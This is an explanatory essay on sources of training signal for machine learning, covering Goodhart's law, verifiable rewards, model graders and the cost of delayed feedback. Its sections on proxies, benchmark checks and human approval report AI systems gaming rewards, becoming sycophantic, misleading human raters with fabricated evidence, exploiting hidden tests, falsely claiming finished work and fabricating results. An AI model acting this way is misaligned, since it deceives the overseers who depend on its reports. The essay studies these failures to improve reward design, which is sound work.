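# Learning reward signals for tasks that neither programs nor people can score

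## What a training signal is, and which tasks lack one

Machine learning builds a program by automatically and repeatedly adjusting it until it does a task well. A training signal is any label, score or reward that guides these adjustments by measuring how well the system did. The main kinds of machine learning differ in the form this signal takes.

In supervised learning, the training signal is a correct answer attached to each example. An email provider that wants a spam filter collects messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate, and the training procedure adjusts the filter until its guesses match the marks. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a number, called the reward, that scores each attempt the system makes. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, without anyone supplying the correct answer. A robot vacuum cleaner could learn its route this way, with the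 grams of dust in its bin at the end of each run as the reward. Nobody has to know the best route through the flat, but somebody has to choose dust as the measure.

Sometimes only a person can score an attempt, and there are far too many attempts for people to read. The usual solution is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a person would give. A company with a customer-service chatbot might pay staff to compare a few thousand pairs of replies, train a model to predict which reply they would prefer, and use it to score millions of replies that staff will never see. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post by OpenAI on its training methods, explains that the company optimises a reward model's prediction of a person's verdict because a person has to check carefully whether a response is helpful or accurate.

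*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how group relative policy optimisation, a widely used procedure for training language models, turns scores into learning. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt receives a reward. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with positive results become more likely, and those with negative results become less likely. If a model tries a sum eight times and gets two right answers (reward 1) and six wrong ones (reward 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A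 signal is therefore useful only as far as it separates better attempts from worse ones. Eight rival plans for a metro line have no rewards to put into the formula, because their merits will not show for ten years.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that "in reality the training signal has to come from somewhere". Textbook accounts mostly assume that a reward is already available. A system cannot learn a task without a signal, and it may learn something nobody wanted if the signal is wrong.

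### The three sources, and the six cells

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal could come from. Its vocabulary is still useful for introducing the problem.

An algorithmic signal is one that a program can compute, such as who won a game of Go or whether a list of numbers is in order. A human signal comes from people, who either demonstrate the task, for example by labelling an image or steering a robot by remote control, or judge attempts at it. A reward model that learns from people's judgements also counts as a human signal, since its scores are only as good as those judgements. The remaining tasks are beyond human scale, meaning that a person can neither perform them nor observe them well enough to judge. Combining these three categories with the two kinds of learning gives six combinations,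 and the paper gives one example of each.

| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Programs can supply the training signal for the tasks in the left-hand column. An existing algorithm can generate correct examples of how a data structure behaves for as long as training lasts, and a game has its own score. The tasks in the middle column need human judgment. No formula picks out the photographs with a dog in them, but people can label them, and a passenger can tell good driving from bad without being able to write down the rule, which is why "well" is in quotation marks. For the tasks in the right-hand column, human judgment isn't enough either. A ten-year forecast has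 a correct answer, but it won't be known until too late to use as a label. A transit system has costs, risks and effects on different groups of passengers that no single planner can consider all at once.

According to the paper, most machine learning in 2018 dealt with tasks in two of these cells, the top centre (image classification and similar tasks) and the bottom left (games). There was also some work on learning algorithms, in the top left. Researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgements, and there seemed to be no general method for the two cells on the right.

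Christiano and colleagues gave economic policy, the advance of science and the security of a large computer network as examples of these harder tasks. They wrote that we cannot compute demonstrations or rewards for such tasks "even with human assistance", and that there was no clear method for getting a meaningful signal. They called some of these tasks beyond human scale because a single person can neither perform them nor understand the large volume of observations well enough to judge what an agent is doing. A person might be able to judge an agent's performance after a long enough wait, they wrote, for instance from several years of growth figures. But such feedback is "very slow to learn from", and they concluded that there was "no way to learn how to perform such tasks much better than a human".

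This is narrower than it may sound. The words "much better than a human" still allow for a system that matches human planners by copying them. Christiano and colleagues discuss this option for comparing two transit designs. One could train a model to imitate human verdicts, which may be far from the best available, or to predict long-term results, but each new data point would then take ten years to collect. The words "a single human" also don't rule out many people, or people with machine help. The paper's own proposal, iterated amplification, depends on that possibility and splits a task into parts small enough for people to judge.

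The claim also combines two obstacles that can occur separately, delay and volume. Growth figures arrive late, though they are short enough for anyone to read. A large network's logs are available immediately, but there are too many for anyone to read, so a method that deals with delay may not help with them.

The paper supports these claims with examples. Its experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, chosen because a program could check the answers. The experiments test the proposed remedy on a small scale, but they don't show whether economic policy or network security lacks a usable signal.

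### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting training signals for more tasks. First, supervised and reinforcement learning are powerful wherever a signal exists, so a signal for a new task makes that task trainable. Second, people who lack a signal seldom give up. They instead reward something they can measure in the short term that correlates with the result they care about.

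Such a stand-in is called a proxy, and the result it stands in for is the true outcome. Proxies are often good enough to use, but optimising them hard causes problems. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, quotes two versions of the law. Goodhart wrote in 1984 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version, from 1996, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

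The proxy and the true outcome rose and fell together across the behaviour that people observed. But training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that nobody had observed when they checked the correlation, and some of it scores well for reasons unrelated to the true outcome. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to do the task better, but later it may not be. This is why, according to the RLHF Book lecture, optimising a proxy tends to improve the true objective at first and then make it worse. OpenAI's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) describes the same danger for reward models, where optimising the predicted score too much can hinder true performance.

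The 2018 paper illustrates the law with user satisfaction. User ratings are easy to collect and plausibly track long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to measure. But an agent that maximises ratings may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

A milder failure of the same kind occurred seven years later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user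 feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The case therefore doesn't show how much the clicks alone contributed. Before release, a trial with a small number of users had looked favourable, but those users' approval was close to what training had rewarded. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

A reward computed by a program can also fail to measure the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which the 2018 paper cites, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent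 more than human players. The program counted the points correctly, but the points were only a proxy for racing. Anyone who builds a reward for a harder task has to check whether a number that looks objective is also just a proxy.

### What has changed since 2018

Some tasks, such as driving "well", can be judged by people but not scored by a program. Reinforcement learning from human judgements provides a training signal for such tasks, and it is now an ordinary part of building a chatbot. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT first with supervised learning on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them.

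The larger change is in the algorithmic column, where mathematics and programming have joined games. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on reinforcement learning for language models, explains that for many tasks it is hard to demonstrate how to reach the right result but easy to check the result itself. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or run a piece of code against its tests. Researchers call such a signal a verifiable reward. As Yang and colleagues recount, models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 reached strong performance in mathematics and code this way, and the method can score huge numbers of attempts without human review. The mathematical work whose results a program can check, which the 2018 paper filed under "advancing the scientific frontier", has therefore moved to the left of the table.

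*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that verifiable rewards are less noisy than human preferences but that successes may be rare. If a problem is so hard that every attempt in the group fails, the formula above provides no training signal. The review adds that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and it treats them as a complement to human feedback.

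For tasks that no program can check, developers increasingly use models to grade the answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes using rules or test cases to supply the reward when answers are easy to check. For harder cases, the model being trained also scores attempts against rubrics (written lists of what a good answer contains), and it is trained to judge as well as to answer. By DeepSeek's own account, this needs only a small set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 were also trained with rubric-like criteria, and that the practice is often only partly documented.

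Grading models greatly expand the set of tasks in the middle column, but it is doubtful that they extend to those in the right-hand column. A rubric records what people already believe a good answer looks like. A grader that applies it a million times costs less than a person but has no more information about how a transit system will do in ten years. Yang and colleagues write that the scores from learned reward models and model judges "remain proxies for the intended objective", and they count tasks whose quality depends on long-term consequences among those without a deterministic check. Graders that help a person find errors the person would have missed are more promising.

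Short-term predictions can be trained using the outcome as the signal. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small, 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, and rewarded it based on what happened. The model matched or beat the accuracy of o1, even though the outcomes were noisy. The questions had already resolved, so training did not have to wait for the outcomes.

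*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) waits for real outcomes before updating the model. Each evening the system gives an agent a batch of questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent searches the web and submits a probability for each. The following evening the system looks up the answers, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Three openly available models improved in accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) over successive rounds. The true outcome served as the signal without a human judge, which is the kind of signal the top right cell lacked. But these outcomes arrived within a day. If they took ten years, the same loop would complete only one round in that time, and this delay is the main obstacle to applying the method to the cell's original example. Another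 obstacle is that a transit planner, unlike someone forecasting the weather, changes what happens and never sees how the rejected design would have done.

The 2018 description has held up best for the remaining cell, at the bottom right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about research into making AI systems safe, but its definitions apply more widely. Some tasks have no clear criteria and are still easy to supervise. For example, people cannot say exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, yet they recognise one reliably. The paper calls a task hard to supervise if it lacks clear criteria and human judgement on it is systematically wrong. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, although they lacked evidence for it. A reward model trained on those physicists'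 verdicts would have given high marks to work on the aether, and more verdicts from the same people would not have corrected the error.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report "minimal progress" on training models to do such tasks reliably, despite considerable effort. This is an expert judgment rather than a measurement, and a model that isn't reliable could still be of some use. The judgment still looks about right for transit plans. Developers can now train a model to agree with experienced planners, at a scale nobody could manage in 2018, but they have no established way to train one whose plans turn out much better than the planners' own.

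## Finding out what feedback a task can give

Before building a reward for a task, one should find out what feedback the task already offers. The label "beyond human scale" is too coarse because it covers results that come years later, results that nobody sees, and results too large for anyone to read. One can distinguish these cases by asking six questions.

1. Can a program check the result?
2. Can a person judge it in a reasonable time?
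3. Does anyone ever observe the true outcome?
4. How late does it arrive?
5. Can anyone trace it to the action that caused it?
6. Do people agree on what counts as good?

It helps to write down the true outcome before answering. For example, a program that checks whether a government's budget balances is checking a proxy for the success of economic policy, since few people think a balanced budget is the policy's whole purpose. Being able to write that program is therefore not enough to answer yes to the first question for economic policy.

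Sorting a list gets a good answer to every question. Economic policy, science and network security get much worse answers, each in a different way. The answers for these three fields are rough and describe typical cases.

| | Sorting a list | Economic policy | Science | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check it? | Yes | No, only single figures such as inflation | Proofs and calculations, but not the value of an idea | Defence against known attacks, but not against all attacks |
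| Can a person judge it in time? | Yes, if the list is short | Not reliably | Small results, but new ideas much less reliably | No, there are too many logs to read |
| Does anyone observe the true outcome? | Yes | In part | Often, when others test or use the result | Not always, since some intrusions stay unseen |
| How late? | At once | Years | Days to decades | Seconds to never |
| Can anyone trace it to the action? | Yes | Poorly, since much else moves an economy | In part, since results build on many people's work | In part, since attackers also change what they do |
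| Do people agree on what is good? | Yes | No, they weigh jobs, prices and fairness differently | On proofs mostly, on importance often not | On break-ins mostly, on how much inconvenience to accept less so |

Getting results sooner would not solve the hardest problem in economic policy, which is tracing results to their causes. Growth figures arrive, but a country has only one history, so nobody can see how it would have done under a different policy. Sooner results would not solve the problem in network security either, where a quiet month may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked or that an intruder has gone unnoticed.

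Science does better because other people test and reuse its results. Bowkis and colleagues think this repeated testing corrects individual scientists' errors of judgement. They think it works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Even in physics, correction can be slow. Physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

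The answers can differ between tasks in the same field. Forecasting next month's inflation is part of economic policy, yet the forecast can be checked within weeks against a published number. Conversely, a task that looks easy to check may contain many decisions that no program can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what happens. A program can count the failures the agent finds, but it cannot tell whether those decisions were sensible. The six questions are therefore worth asking about the parts of a task as well as the whole.

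### Crisp tasks and tasks that are easy to supervise

People can sometimes judge a task reliably even when nobody can write down its criteria, as the example of the bus showed. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls tasks with clear criteria crisp and tasks without them fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt his terms. Experts reliably agree on the answer to a crisp task, such as checking a mathematical proof, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one. Recognising a bus and deciding what a research paper implies are both fuzzy tasks, but the first is easy to supervise and the second can be hard.

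Language models already write well, but this is weak evidence about how they will do on tasks that people misjudge. Readers can judge writing reliably, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback explains the success better than training on checkable tasks, which some people expect to improve performance on fuzzy ones too.

A crisp task can also be hard for people to judge. Tests may show within seconds that a long program is faulty, while someone who reads it for ten minutes misses the fault.

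In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although much of its 2025 research on supervising capable models focused on them. (Bowkis and colleagues cite him when they report "minimal progress", so their remark is not independent evidence.) Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning. He is more hopeful about making fuzzy work measurable. His team measures how well a model behaves by having a second model try to provoke it into misbehaving while a third scores the exchange. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. For other research, he suggests writing a rubric and revising it until models can no longer easily exploit it.

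Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. Although a measure can make the daily work crisp, someone still has to judge what a good score implies about the true outcome, and they consider that judgement fuzzy and hard to supervise.

### Where a program's check misses the goal

Programming looks like the best case for automatic checking, and SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability in models. Its 500 problems come from real issues in open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else broke. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

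OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. For example, one problem concerned a tool that ignored Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16 percent of the full set, but the review did not cover the problems that o3 solved reliably.

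Some models passed unfair tests anyway, because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the release that introduced the parameter. If such a test served as a reward, an attempt that used the memorized name would earn 1 and one that fixed the bug under a different name would earn 0, so training would make recall more likely.

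OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. Again, some tests rejected good work, while others checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Checking too little was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review. Lenient tests are probably the greater danger in a reward, because training reinforces whatever passes. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to programmers having written the tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every valid solution must do.

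A model can also attack the check itself, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did when the research organisation METR (2026) tested it on software tasks. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids.

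METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several long tasks then have no data. METR regards none of these figures as robust. The estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how people treated the cheating, and they could only make that choice for cheating they detected.

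### Where people approve of wrong answers

When no program can check a result, the natural fallback is to ask people, but their approval can rise while the work gets no better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem.

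The researchers compared the models before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on the same task and one trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests, because human raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

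Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
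|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement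 learning itself.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had little time and no assistance. The programming reward was also designed to imitate superficial checking. We therefore can't infer from these figures how often current models mislead expert reviewers. But Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had the right answers. Someone who collects approval ratings for economic plans could see the same rise in approval but would have no measure of correctness to compare it with.

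In more recent experiments with much stronger models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. In some conversations, a reward model predicted how far each of at least 12 candidate replies would shift the person's opinion, and the system sent the one it rated most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average, but leading commercial models gained less than one point. Across the experiments, the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also reduced factual accuracy.

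Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that listeners hardly notice false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, seemingly because they wrote more, averaging 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

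This suggests limiting the length of answers that people have to rate, but the experiment didn't test that. Its participants were talking about politics for a survey, and nobody was paying them to find errors. The timing of the verdict also matters. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so an opinion recorded straight after a conversation may differ considerably from the person's eventual opinion.

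Raters can also be misled if they rely on a model's own account of its work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. Any claim of success on an impossible task is plainly false, but someone has to check the claim when the task is merely difficult.

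Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour from its author's experience, including overselling work and playing down problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The trade publication R&D World quotes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". If the reward for scientific work depended only on the written report, it could reinforce such fabrications.

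### Choosing the next step

Start with whether people agree on what counts as good. If they don't, no training method will settle the disagreement, and somebody has to decide which standard the reward will follow. Then look for a signal that already exists, in this order:

1. If a program can check the true outcome, use the program. First try it on correct solutions that take an unusual form and on wrong ones that look right.
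2. If people can judge the result in the time available, use their judgements. First compare a sample of their verdicts with known answers, and include persuasive wrong answers in the sample.
3. If the true outcome arrives soon and one can trace it to the action, wait for it and use it as the reward.

If none of these works, the remedy depends on what is missing. When the outcome comes too late, developers can estimate what they would lose by waiting and look for an early measurement that predicts it. When nobody observes the outcome, they can stage cases with known answers, such as a planted intrusion. If the outcome is visible but its cause is not, they can compare similar cases that were treated differently, or build a simulation in which they can try both treatments. If the result is too large or difficult for a person to judge, they can split it into parts, give the judge help, or train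 on similar tasks with known answers and test whether the skill carries over.

A task with several of these problems needs several remedies. Planners designing a transit system, for example, would have to agree on how to weigh cost against access, find early signs of how passengers will use the lines, and get help comparing designs that are too complex for any one of them to assess.

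## What it costs to wait for the real outcome

Rewarding the true outcome avoids the flaws of proxies, so designers should work out how much harm waiting for it would do before they build a substitute. Late feedback can cause four problems, and a task may have any of them without the others.

- Calendar time: a forester who plants two varieties of oak in thousands of plots will get a clear comparison, but only after decades.
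- Few independent trials: a space agency may send one probe to Jupiter in ten years, so it cannot average over many attempts.
- Noise: a poker player sees the result of every hand within minutes, but luck decides so many hands that skill shows only over thousands of them.
- Credit assignment: a chess player knows the result as soon as the game ends, but still has to work out which of forty moves lost it.

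Economic policy has all four. Calendar time is the most obvious cost, but it is often the easiest to bear.

### Delay when many trials run at once

Researchers study delay on its own in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options without knowing their average payoffs. The learner's regret is the reward it has missed by not always choosing the best option.

Suppose an online shop sends 1,000 parcels a day, each in one of two kinds of packaging, and finds out ten days later whether each parcel arrived intact. The shop sends 10,000 parcels before it learns anything, but that is less than 3 percent of the year's total, and results then come in every day. Over the year, the shop does almost as well as it would have with instant results.

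*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani and colleagues, 2013) compares proven results for such problems. Delay adds to the regret if each option has a fixed average payoff, but multiplies it if the payoffs can change arbitrarily, as though an opponent were setting them. The paper's own bounds depend on the largest number of results outstanding at any one time, which is about 10,000 in the shop's case. *Parallel Contextual Bandits in Wireless Handover Optimization* (2019) describes a learner that gets its results once every *n* decisions as being in the same position as *n* learners who face the same options side by side.

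Even some confusion about causes is bearable if there are enough decisions. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017), the learner receives only totals, with no record of which choice earned what. If it has bounds on the mean and variance of the delay, its expected regret from each inferior option is at most of the order of

log(TΔ²)/Δ + E[τ] + V(τ).

Here T is the number of decisions, Δ is how much worse the option is than the best one, and E[τ] and V(τ) are the mean and variance of the delay. The delay terms do not grow with T, so they matter less as decisions accumulate.

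By the same reasoning, a model could make 100,000 ten-year forecasts this afternoon and receive 100,000 labels in 2036. Those labels would be useful, but less so than labels for 100,000 forecasts spread over many decades, because one war or pandemic could make thousands of the forecasts wrong at once. Economies also change, so delay might multiply the regret rather than just add to it.

### Detecting a small gain in growth

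Suppose that someone wants to know whether a new policy raises annual growth by 0.1 percentage points compared with the current one. Assume that countries adopt one policy or the other at random and keep it for five years. Assume also that, for reasons unrelated to the policy, their average growth over those years varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases needed for each policy is then

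n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 / 0.1)² ≈ 6,270.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. The last factor is the squared ratio of the noise to the effect. If 100 countries try each policy, which uses nearly every country in the world, the test needs 63 rounds, or about 315 years.

| True gain in annual growth | Cases per policy | Five-year rounds | Years |
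|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 63 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 points | 251 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.2 points | 1,568 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.1 points | 6,272 | 63 | 315 |

Waiting is therefore reasonable for policies with very large effects, but most of the choices an adviser could improve probably have small ones. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth is still worth having, since it makes an economy about 5 percent larger after fifty years.

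The assumptions are generous in treating countries as independent, because countries trade with their neighbours and suffer the same crises. If countries adopted policies in blocs of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same bloc, the test would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many cases and take about 880 years. On the other hand, economists can predict part of a country's growth from its past. If they could account for three-quarters of the variance, the standard deviation would fall to 1 point and the wait to 80 years.

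Instead of waiting for statistical significance, a learning system could shift a little towards whichever policy did better in each round and let its mistakes average out. But with 100 countries trying each policy, the better one would come out ahead in only about 64 percent of rounds. The system would move in the wrong direction in more than a third of them, and it would have only twenty rounds in a century to average out those mistakes.

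### Many actions and one result

So far, the example has treated a policy as a single action. But a government makes thousands of decisions in five years, and one growth figure reflects all of them. Language models that work as agents have a similar problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that such an agent typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns per task. In one software set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Common training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit. If one wrong command in the third turn makes the attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it are penalized just as much.

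How fast the cost rises with the number of actions depends on the task. Two studies reach very different answers.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes an experiment in which a model labeled handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The model received a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one. Every reward came immediately, but the training procedure also credited earlier labels, as if they might have caused it. Each step further back received a fraction γ of the credit given to the step after it. The researchers set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon length, and tried values of h from 1 to 256. Only the label just given received credit when h was 1, but hundreds of irrelevant earlier labels shared the credit when h was 256.

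Reinforcement learning uses a batch of attempts to estimate how to adjust the model, and this estimate, the policy gradient, varies from batch to batch. Hilton and colleagues derived that its covariance, a measure of this variation, is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong actions. Neither depends on h. The bracket is zero when h = 1 and about 254 when h = 256. If we treat Σ and Π as single numbers and Π is a hundredth of Σ, raising the horizon from h = 1 to h = 256 multiplies the variance by about 3.5. If the two are equal, it multiplies the variance by 255. A batch *c* times as large offsets a variance *c* times as large, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

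To test this, the researchers counted how many labels the model had to produce in training before it reached 99 percent accuracy. Plotted against the horizon, h, the counts lay close to a straight line, though less so for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons the count fell as h rose, which the researchers attribute to a probable fault in their training settings. Because no reward was delayed, the experiment measures the added training that credit assignment requires separately from the time spent waiting for outcomes.

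In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper penalty for waiting. They chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer became an input to the next, and they rewarded the model only if the final answer was right, which requires every step to succeed. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about once in 3 tries, a chain of 50 once in 194, and a chain of 100 once in about 37,600. In their mathematical model, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to the number of attempts times the success rate, so training directly on long chains needs batches that grow exponentially with chain length.

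The experiments trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on chains of up to five problems. Before training, the model solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 percent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1 percent, so keeping track of intermediate results seems to be a separate skill. It solved 3.6 percent of five-problem chains before training and 1.5 percent after training only on chains of that length. Five problems are too few to confirm exponential growth, so that part of the claim rests on the mathematics.

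The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the reward. In the digit task, each label is scored independently of earlier ones and the scores are added, so every attempt contains some signal, even if the other labels add a lot of noise. In the chained problems, an attempt is rewarded only if every step is right, so the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A single mistake reduces the reward to zero, which doesn't show how far the attempt got.

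Neither set of assumptions fits most real tasks. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that steps in most environments are not independent. They also left out exploration, the search for actions that earn any reward at all. The calculation for chains assumes that mistakes are common and can't be corrected. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a chain of 50 steps succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes does better still.

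Anyone estimating what it takes to learn a real task from its outcome should therefore ask whether a single error ruins the result. In much of economic policy, the effects of separate decisions add together, so a badly designed tax does not undo a good school reform. In network defence, one error can ruin the result, because an attacker may need only one unguarded entrance.

### Effective horizon length

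In her 2020 report on forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra combined noise, rare rewards and delay into a single quantity, the "effective horizon length". AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes it as the average amount of data a model has to process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each roughly equivalent to one second of a person's experience.

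In the growth example, each result arrived after five years, but telling whether a change had raised growth by 0.1 points took about 12,500 five-year cases, or roughly 62,700 country-years. By analogy with Cotra's definition, that total is the effective horizon. It is more than ten thousand times as long as the delay, almost entirely because of noise.

Cotra assumed that the amount of training data a model needs grows in proportion to this quantity. In Hilton and colleagues' toy task, one part of the data requirement stays fixed and only the other grows with the explicit horizon, so a longer horizon requires less data than Cotra's assumption would suggest. They add that it is unclear whether the fixed part becomes negligible in realistic tasks. Their experiment also had no rare rewards, which could increase the amount of data needed.

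METR's similarly named time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time, and not how much data the model needed to learn them. METR (2026) warns against extrapolating the time horizon to months or years. All the tasks in one of its collections are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

### How many bits a result contains

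The philosopher Toby Ord measured the disadvantage of late results in bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), compares two stages of language model training.

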